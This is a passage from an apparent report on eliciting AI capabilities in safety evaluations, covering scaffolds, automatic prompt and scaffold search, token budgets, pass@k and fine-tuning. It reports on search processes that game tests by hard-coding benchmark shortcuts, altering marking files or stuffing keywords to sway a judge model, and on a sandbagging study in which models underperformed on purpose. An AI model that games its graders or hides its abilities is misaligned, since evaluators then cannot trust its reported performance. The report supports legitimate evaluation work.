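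The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern on investment-banking tasks, where the scaffold had a modest effect on quality but a large one on running time.

In a small comparison, luck can easily look like a scaffold effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved between 6 and 10 of 15 tasks, depending on the scaffold. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed, its total rose from 11 to 13.

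### When the scaffold matters, and which to use

A scaffold affects results most when it lacks something the task requires. In ARC-AGI-3, this was a record of earlier moves and plans, and even a model as strong as Astra could not fully compensate for its absence. Once a scaffold provides suitable tools, enough memory and a reliable way to submit, extra components often add little. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, finds that more complex scaffolds are not reliably better. On a set of software tasks, it lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. These figures come from different teams, so they show only roughly how the range has narrowed.

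The right scaffold also depends on the purpose of the test. To compare models fairly, a tester can run them all in one scaffold with the same tools and limits. The scaffold still has to suit each model reasonably well, because identical conditions can lower one model's score more than another's. If Heron relies on its earlier reasoning and another model doesn't, a scaffold that discards reasoning will disadvantage Heron.

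To estimate the most each model can do, the tester should choose the best scaffold for each model separately. Suppose Heron and the rival produce these invented scores on 100 test tasks:

| Scaffold | Heron | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Common scaffold | 61% | 55% |
| Best scaffold found for each model | 64% | 72% |

A company that must use the common scaffold should choose Heron, while someone assessing what an attacker could do should use the second row. Better agents have overturned the results of some real cybersecurity tests.

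For the second row, the tester should try the developer's own scaffold, a simple one and at least one alternative on the development tasks, then measure the best one on the test tasks. Software can also search for new scaffolds automatically. Each model should get similar tuning effort, or the comparison will partly reflect differences in that effort. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its original time-horizon study, and less on the others. All the scaffolds also need adequate token budgets, since Triframe's advisers and raters use tokens that a simple loop could use for further actions.

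## Automatic search for better prompts and scaffolds

An evaluator who tunes Heron's prompts and scaffold by hand can try only a few versions, and the choice depends on that person's skill and habits. Software can try many more. A language model, the proposer, writes new versions of the prompt or scaffold, and the software keeps those that raise Heron's score. Most methods follow the same loop:

1. Run the model on the development tasks with the starting version and record the scores.
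2. Show the proposer an existing version, with feedback on how it did, and ask for a change.
3. Score the changed version on development tasks.
4. Keep it if it does better, or combine it with other good versions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.
6. Run the winner once on test tasks that played no part in the search.

The methods differ mainly in what the proposer may change and what feedback it receives.

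### From scores to written feedback

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method called OPRO. The proposer is given earlier prompts with their scores and writes new ones. The best of these beat human-written prompts by up to 8% on GSM8K and by up to 50% on tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But the scores don't show why a prompt failed. According to *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025), OPRO's success depends strongly on the model, and smaller models have difficulty using a long history of attempts.

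Many systems call a model several times, for instance once to write a search query and again to answer from the results. DSPy is a software framework for building such pipelines and tuning their prompts automatically. Tuning is difficult because a wrong final answer doesn't reveal which prompt was at fault. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, a method that proposes instructions and solved examples for every call. It tests combinations of these on small batches of tasks and fits a statistical model to predict which other combinations will score well. MIPRO beat the alternatives on five of seven pipelines, by as much as 13% in accuracy.

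### GEPA step by step

GEPA, from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, gives the proposer much more to work with. It divides the development tasks into feedback tasks, which the proposer may study, and selection tasks, which only supply scores. Each round then runs as follows:

1. GEPA picks a candidate (a full set of prompts for the pipeline) and one prompt within it to improve.
2. It runs the candidate on a few feedback tasks and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
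3. The proposer works out from this material what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new candidate on the same few tasks. If the score improves, the candidate joins the pool and GEPA scores it on all the selection tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the selection tasks.

GEPA chooses which candidate to build on from those that achieve the best score on at least one selection task. It drops any candidate that another dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. GEPA uses this rule because a search that always builds on the candidate with the best average can get stuck. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. A dominates C, but B stays because it solves a task that A doesn't. GEPA then picks A three times as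 often as B, since A has the best score on three tasks and B on one. On four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score from 48.8% to 61.3%, whereas always building on the best candidate raised it to 54.9%.

The winning prompts contain a lot of advice. For a pipeline that searches for documents twice, the starting prompt only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version explains that the second query should look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the query should name the region. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's prompts for science and algebra also came to explain how to do the task, and roughly doubled in length.

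### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. They gave GRPO 24,000 runs on each benchmark. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B, a small open model:

| Benchmark | Starting prompts | GRPO | GEPA | Runs GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
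| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2% | 48.9% | 54.9% | 3,936 |

The paper's headline claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. Counting the whole search, GEPA used about a sixth as many runs as GRPO on average. It used most of those runs to score candidate prompts rather than to learn from failures.

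The comparison probably favors GEPA somewhat. GRPO learned only from scores, while GEPA also had written feedback, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of runs for reinforcement learning. GRPO scored six points higher on AIME-2025, but that is a difference of less than two of the 30 problems. Still, the results show that prompt search can find large gains without access to the weights and on a budget too small for much reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0% to 65.2%, compared with 58.7% for a later version of MIPRO.

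Other researchers have had mixed results with such searches. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised the score on new mathematics problems by 7.6 points. On HotpotQA, SkillOpt, a related method that edits a document of advice for the model, accepted one of 20 proposed changes. That change raised the score on the selection tasks by 15.6 points but lowered it on new tasks by 3.2.

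Even a few thousand runs can be expensive when each is a long task. At the $50 per run allowed for Heron's hacking test, 3,936 runs would cost about $197,000. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) cut the cost of a scaffold search by 67% to 80%, with similar final performance, by testing candidates on fewer tasks and choosing the ones that best distinguished them.

### Rewriting the scaffold

The newest methods let the proposer rewrite the scaffold's code. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code as the proposer and gave it the code, scores and full transcripts of every earlier version. In the paper's most demanding experiment, the proposer read a median of 82 files per round. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours. The transcripts seem to matter a great deal. In text classification, the best scaffold scored 56.7% on the search tasks when the proposer could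 read the transcripts, but 41.3% when it had only code and scores.

Lee and colleagues also ran a search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting scaffold scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for a hand-built scaffold that the search started from. The gap is about one and a half tasks, and the search used the same 89 tasks. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, but that check can't rule out luck as the reason for the higher score.

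Later systems organise the search differently. In *HarnessFlow* (2026), a separate search algorithm chooses which scaffold to improve, based on each scaffold's score and how often the search has already built on it. A coding agent then makes the changes. *StarHarness* (2026) hides the selection tasks from the proposer. It also saves money by immediately rejecting any change that fixes none of the tasks the proposer has chosen.

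Scaffold search does not always beat simpler uses of the same budget. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that scaffold search did no better on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than simple ways of using more computation per task, and that its scaffolds generalised poorly. On ARC-AGI-3, however, scaffolds evolved for the task beat a search baseline by 80% at the same budget. This result is plausible because the standard scaffold for those games lacked the memory that models needed.

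### When the best candidate is merely lucky

The best of several noisy scores is usually too high, as the earlier example of ten equal protocols showed. The size of the error depends on the number of candidates and the number of tasks. Suppose the proposer writes several prompts for Heron and none makes any difference, so that Heron has a 40% chance of success on every task with each of them. With n development tasks, the typical error in a score is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ n). The best of four equal candidates will on average score about 1.03 typical errors too high, and the best of 16 about 1.77. The winner's expected score is then:

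| Development tasks | One prompt | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 50% | 57% |
| 100 | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| 400 | 40% | 43% | 44% |

With 25 tasks and 16 prompts, the evaluators would report a gain of 17 points that doesn't exist. On new tasks, the winning prompt would average 40% again. If the danger threshold were 50%, they would wrongly classify Heron as dangerous.

An automatic prompt search can greatly overstate its own gains when it has few questions for choosing between prompts. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran the prompt optimizer GEPA with 16 selection questions and scored the resulting prompts on 600 others. On a question-classification test, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On a test of sorting bank customers' messages, it reported 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. With 256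 selection questions, the reported and real gains differed by at most three points. The prompts themselves were not noticeably better, because scoring each candidate on more questions left less of the budget for trying others. A small selection set may therefore be enough to find a good prompt, but its score should be measured on a larger set of separate questions.

Luck can also lead the search to a worse prompt. With 16 selection questions, the later version of MIPRO returned prompts for the banking test that were 1.6 points worse than the starting one, although its own scores implied a gain of five points. An evaluator who reported only the selected prompt's test score would understate the model's ability. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, recommends measuring the starting prompt on the test set before the search begins. The study's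 searches gained five to seven points on 20 consultations, but the gain disappeared on 47 others.

Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about six points. Measuring a gain of only a few points takes several hundred questions.

### Shortcuts and faulty marking

Testing a scaffold on new tasks doesn't reveal that it relies on a shortcut if the shortcut works on those tasks too. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran three search methods on LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test. Of the 35 search questions, 21 included an option to the effect that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven. This was the right answer in all 21, and all three methods produced scaffolds that favored it. With one of these scaffolds, a small model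 correctly answered all 53 test questions containing such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the proposer wrote a 503-line program that solved every search task without calling the tested model, so the perfect score is no evidence of what that model can do. The program listed where objects usually are and how to heat, cool or clean them. Ding and colleagues suggest that the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, already had knowledge of the benchmark. Less extreme cases are harder to judge, because any prompt from a stronger model may contain knowledge that the tested model lacks. Like Medprompt's bank of solved questions, such a prompt is acceptable in a safety test only if the attackers of concern could supply the same knowledge.

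To find out where a gain came from, Ding and colleagues also test the original scaffold with as much computation as the new one uses, and the new scaffold with any detected shortcuts disabled. In 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The remaining third or so is an upper limit on real improvement, since some shortcuts may have gone undetected. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, most of the gain remained after accounting for shortcuts and extra computation, but two of the five improved scaffolds did worse than the originals on new bugs.

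A search will also exploit errors in the marking. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search that reported a spurious perfect score on 30 secure-programming tasks, where the original scaffold had scored 46.7. The paper warns that a search can write the search tasks into the scaffold, or alter the marking files if it can reach them. When another model does the marking, persuasive wording may be enough to raise the score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a search found that certain keywords raised the marking model's scores and added them to every explanation, but the agent found defects no more accurately than before. As *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) points out, held-out tasks test whether a gain generalises, not whether the evaluation that produced it was sound. Evaluators should keep the marking files out of the search's reach, and read both the winning prompt or code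 and a sample of the answers it produced.

### Using a prompt on another model

A prompt optimised for one model may work less well on another. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) also found that several models solved more chess puzzles with prompts optimised for other models. But in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts optimised for other models lowered accuracy on a logical inference test by an average of 1.4%. Evaluators can start with an old prompt when testing a new model, but they should repeat the search before concluding that the new model is weaker.

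### What a safety evaluator gains

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) warns against relying on any single team's assumptions in hacking tests. Automatic search reduces this reliance. It also lets evaluators describe their effort precisely, by listing the starting scaffold, the proposer, the development tasks and the number of runs, so that another team can apply the same effort to a different model. The proposer must be listed because it can change the results. When Hu and Tang replaced a small model's own suggestions with those of a larger one, the small model's gains on question classification rose from 14–24 points to 26–33 points. Results also vary between searches with identical settings, so a single search may not be representative.

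Search can also show how much a prompt can hurt a model's performance. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find prompts that lowered the score. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to the instructions cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of writing its answer.

Microsoft's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, lists prompt optimisation among the ways to maximise a model's performance in dangerous-capability tests. Automatic search can also be used to find safer systems. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites work in which an evolutionary search over multi-agent scaffolds improved safety by 79.4%.

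A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If Heron fails every development task, every candidate scores zero, and GEPA adds no new ones to its pool because none improves the score. Evaluators can partly avoid this by giving credit for intermediate steps. A search can also fail because the proposer refuses to help with a dangerous task. Evaluators also have to decide when a search has run long enough.

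Prompts may not reveal any of the ability that a model is hiding. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them, partly by giving them solved examples and sixteen other prompts. The second team expected hidden ability to produce unusually large gains, but one sandbagging model gained less from the prompts than honest models did, and the method largely misled the team. An automatic search would have tried more prompts, but it would have had the same problem if none of them raised the score.

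## Token budgets, repeated attempts and best-of-n sampling

After choosing a prompt and a scaffold, the evaluators must decide how many tokens Heron may use on each task and how many attempts it gets. If the budget is small, a failure may mean only that Heron ran out of tokens. If Heron gets several attempts, the score depends on the method for choosing which answer counts.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much these choices matter. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (three successive versions of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5). They also reused AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

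### The June 2026 budget study

All six models ran in the same ReAct scaffold, which used compaction so that a run could continue beyond the context window. After each submission, the scaffold prompted the model to refine its answer or try a different approach, up to 999 times. A separate model stopped the run if three or more submissions in a row contained the same answer.

Each model had five runs at each task under each of two conditions. With no feedback, the scaffold only confirmed that it had saved the answer. With feedback from an oracle, meaning anything that always has the right answer, the scaffold reported whether the model's answer was correct or how many points it had earned, and ended the run at the first fully correct answer. The hacking tests used only oracle feedback.

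To see what ordinary tests miss, McFadyen and colleagues looked up the budgets that other evaluators had published for the five main benchmarks. Where those were limits on time or turns, they converted them into tokens using their own runs. The last column shows the average gain, in percentage points, between the top of the published range and the study's own cap:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Published budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Gain |
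|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
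| Hacking puzzles | 71 | – | 50 million | – |
| The Last Ones (simulated attack on a company) | 1, with 32 steps | – | 100 million | – |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam may be slightly too high because the exam's published limit covers only the tokens a model writes, while the study's budget also includes the tokens it reads. Feedback mattered on this test too, with a gain of 15.5 points with the oracle and 8.3 without it.

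A larger token budget was unlikely to help on SWE-Bench Pro because the models rarely used all the tokens they had. With oracle feedback, 68.7% of runs ended in a correct answer and 31.0% ended when the model began to repeat itself. Only 0.3% reached the token limit, compared with 13.2% on TerminalBench.

### Reading a budget curve

A tester doesn't need a separate experiment for each budget. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. The cumulative success curve then shows, for any budget t:

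y(t) = runs that had succeeded by t tokens ÷ all runs

This assumes that a model given a smaller budget would have worked the same way up to that point. A model that can see its remaining budget may pace itself differently.

If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is only a lower bound on what the same set-up could achieve with more tokens. The study measures the rise over the last doubling of the budget:

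growth at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from one doubling of the token budget by log₁₀ 2, about 0.301, gives the gain per tenfold increase. Suppose Heron has solved 40% of its tasks by 5 million tokens and 43% by the cap of 10 million. Growth at the cap is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. A budget of 100 million tokens might not yield 53%, because the curve may bend after the cap.

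McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if it is below one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten on the hacking puzzles at 50 million. All six had levelled off on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens. However, the threshold is very sensitive to luck. A model made 60 runs at FrontierMath under each condition, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and makes the curve count as rising.

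A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve levelled off apparently because the model could get no further, while Claude Mythos Preview's did so because the model had already completed most of the steps. Some plateaus disappear with more data. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr recalls that a team was confident models would soon stop improving on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. An early graph seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but the scores kept rising.

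### Why the July summary reports a larger gain

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The June paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same two tests. The June gains are smaller mainly because that comparison starts from budgets of 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, by which point the models had already made most of their improvement.

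In an invented example, Heron solves 48% of tasks with 1 million tokens, 59% with 7.3 million and 60% with 10 million. The gain at 10 million tokens is 12 points when measured from 1 million, but one point when measured from 7.3 million. The 12-point gain is also a 25% increase over the starting score, and the July figures are probably relative increases of this kind. The summary reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam when the budget rises from 1 million to 5 million tokens, but the June study found a gain of only 11.9 points over a much wider range.

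The July starting point seems closer to ordinary practice for TerminalBench, because the 7.3 million figure corresponds to a 3.3-hour time limit, while the median limit is 15 minutes.

Budgets also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models complete 80% of the time was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the trend in this length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

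### Longer tasks need more tokens

A fixed budget affects long tasks most. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking puzzles, and compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

If Heron needs 2 million tokens for a one-hour task, it should need between 10 million and 20 million for a ten-hour one. With a cap of 5 million, it would then fail almost every ten-hour task, regardless of its ability. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

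AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the fitted law predicts. From a minute to an hour, the figures rise a thousandfold, but an exponent of at most 1 implies a rise of at most 60 times. The exponent is probably the better guide within the range AISI tested, although individual tasks vary widely around the trend. The exponent may be somewhat too low, because the data exclude tasks that no model solved, including any long ones that needed more tokens than the cap.

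### What newer models do with a large budget

McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it writes to solve them. They left out The Last Ones, which is a single task, and compared models on the other six benchmarks.

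Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks. They were more reliable on all but HealthBench, and wrote fewer tokens per solution on only four. A newer model may look less efficient because it solves harder tasks, so the researchers repeated the comparison on tasks that every model could solve. The results were similar, though FrontierMath had too few such tasks to check.

The two-run rule excludes lucky guesses, which makes sense when comparing models. It is less suitable for a safety test. If Heron has a 10% chance of solving a task on each run, five runs will produce two or more successes only 8% of the time. The task would usually be counted as one Heron can't do, even though an attacker who can keep trying would probably solve it.

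According to AISI's summary, newer models gain disproportionately from extra tokens. In the June study, this pattern was clear on the hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but weak or absent on the other three benchmarks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, an American AI safety institute, finds that the largest useful budget grows over time but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a budget large enough for last year's model is large enough for this year's, or apply a standard correction to old scores.

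### The chance of at least one success

A tester can also use extra tokens for more attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If the tester knew the success rate p on a task, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice, the tester has n runs, of which c succeeded, and estimates pass@k from those counts.

Imagine drawing k of the n runs at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. Every other draw contains a success, so:

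pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Suppose Heron solves a task in 2 of 20 runs, and the tester wants to estimate pass@5. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 runs, and 8,568 of them contain only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 45%, compared with 10% for a single attempt.

Putting the measured 10% into the simpler formula gives 41%. Such estimates are too low on average, because overestimates of p raise the result by less than underestimates lower it. The counting formula, which McFadyen and colleagues take from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is unbiased. It needs at least k runs, and it gives zero if no run succeeded, even though the true chance may be higher.

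The tester should calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. If Heron always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, it will still solve only half with five attempts per task. Applying the simpler formula to the overall rate of 50% would wrongly give 97%.

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, ran GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 of its hardest problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4*). The model solved six problems in each run and eight across both, so pass@2 was 17%, compared with 13% for either run alone. One run used the public web app and the other used Epoch's own scaffold, so chance may not be the only reason the model solved different problems in each.

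*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) studied repeated sampling as a way to use more computing power on a question. But the usefulness of repeated sampling depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer.

### Choosing an answer without knowing which is right

Pass@k counts a task as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt was correct. In best-of-n sampling, a selector must choose one of the n answers, so:

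best-of-n score = pass@n × chance that the selector picks a correct answer when there is one

If pass@5 is 45% and the selector picks a correct answer 70% of the time when there is one, the score is about 31%. Picking at random would bring it back to the single-attempt rate of 10%. A majority vote may do no better than random when the correct answer is rare, because several attempts can make the same mistake.

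Even a fairly good selector can fail when correct answers are very rare. Suppose Heron finds a working attack on 2% of attempts, and a checker approves every working attack but also 5% of those that don't work. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would approve 20 working attacks and 49 that fail. The first approved attack would therefore work only 29% of the time, however many attempts Heron makes. With a perfect checker, 100 attempts would produce a working attack 87% of the time.

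For some tasks, it is fair to assume a perfect checker. An attacker who runs an exploit can see whether it opened the target system, and a proof checker can verify every line of a mathematical argument. The attacker must also be able to make each attempt with few resources and try again after a failure. A wrong step in a laboratory protocol, by contrast, might not show for weeks. In SWE-Bench Pro, the marking tests serve as the perfect checker, but a programmer fixing a new bug may have no such tests.

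A score can benefit from hindsight even when the model receives no feedback. In both conditions of the June study, the researchers gave credit if any submission in a run was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in the no-feedback runs, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, using a model to choose which submission to count recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

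In First Proof (2026), a test of AI on research mathematics, each system chooses which solutions to submit. Expert reviewers mark them, and wrong answers lose points. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that an academic team built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. The extra computation helped without an oracle to pick out correct answers, but a difference of two problems is small, and ProofCouncil cost about 50 times as much.

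A tester can use the same hindsight to choose between models. Suppose Heron and its rival each repair 50 of 100 programs, and 75 of the programs are repaired by at least one of them. A user can reach 75 by trying both models, but only if they can test the repairs before choosing between them. The 75 repairs don't show that the models have different strengths, because two runs of one model with an even chance of repairing each program would also repair 75 between them on average. The tester can find out what the rival adds by comparing the pair with two attempts by Heron.

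### One long attempt or ten short ones

With a fixed total budget, more attempts mean fewer tokens for each. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the whole budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it:

| Benchmark | One long run | At least one of ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
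| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Short attempts work best on questions that a model can answer in one go. On the other three benchmarks, a model has to build up work over many steps, and an attempt that ends too early achieves nothing. The advantage of ten runs also tends to be smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run.

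The right-hand scores assume a perfect selector, which is doubtful for the two benchmarks with the largest gains because neither gives a user a way to check the answers. HealthBench answers are also marked by another model, and the marks are noisy. McFadyen and colleagues found that marks were too high about as often as they were too low, and argue that these errors cancel out. They do cancel in an average, but pass@10 counts the best of ten results, so marks that are too high inflate it.

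For this comparison, a HealthBench answer passed if it scored more than 0.38, and the typical marking error was 0.24. If the errors follow a bell curve, an answer whose correct score is 0.20 has about a 23% chance of passing. If the errors are also independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time. In practice the errors cluster on particular questions, so the effect is probably smaller, but some of the 28-point gain may come from marking noise. On Humanity's Last Exam, the marking model almost never accepted a wrong answer, so marking noise is less likely to explain the gain there.

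A longer run can also lower the score, as with the models that abandoned good HealthBench answers. A cumulative success curve can't show this, because a run that has succeeded once stays counted as a success. McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) among the evidence that longer runs sometimes hurt performance. They also capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call, the level at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. To detect this kind of decline, a tester should plot the score of the answer the model would submit at each budget, as well as the score of the best answer so far.

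### Fixed budgets on unsolved mathematics

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, shows how far a score under a fixed budget can differ from the total over all attempts. The test has 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a computer language for writing proofs that software can check. The checker makes a false success very unlikely, so it is reasonable here to count a conjecture as solved if any attempt succeeds.

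Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%, and the others none. The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all attempts it resolved five conjectures, or 7%:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
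| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per conjecture resolved. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per conjecture resolved. On most of the remaining conjectures, 172 attempts produced nothing.

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so repeating the original test without a larger budget would not have found any of them. Luck also mattered, since problems 548 and 571 were each solved in only one of three attempts.

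Astra's prices were not yet public, so the software charged it at another model's rates, which were about half the real ones. This gave Astra well over $500 per problem, and it solved problem 1 for $405. The researchers later removed that success from the main score. They acknowledge that Astra might have paced itself differently if it had known how much less it really had to spend.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps 3% as Astra's score because the extra attempts varied in budget, set-up and number. That is the right figure for comparing Astra with the other four models, which had no extra attempts. The five solutions are a better measure of what Astra can do at all, but even those may understate its mathematical ability, because it may have found arguments that it couldn't translate into Lean within the budget.

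By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Solutions found outside Epoch AI's own tests do not count towards any model's score, and later models may learn them from their training data.

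## Fine-tuning a model to bring out hidden ability

More tokens and more attempts help only if Heron sometimes performs at its full ability. If it has learned to do badly whenever a task looks like a test, a thousand attempts may all fail for that reason, and the evaluators may never find a prompt that prevents this. Fine-tuning can remove the learned behavior because it changes the model's weights.

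In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators supply demonstrations (examples of good answers), and the model learns to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens the model's own successful attempts, so it needs a grader but no demonstrations.

Bringing out an ability can take far less training than teaching it. If Heron can already repair programs, training only has to remove whatever is stopping it. Redwood Research compares this to removing refusals, which takes very few examples because "do not refuse" is a simple rule, and "do not underperform" is about as simple.

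Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds by chance, because it can strengthen only what the model produces. If Heron succeeds on one attempt in 1,000, a batch of 640 attempts has a 47% chance of containing a success. If it succeeds on one in a million, the chance is below 0.1%.

### Password-locked models

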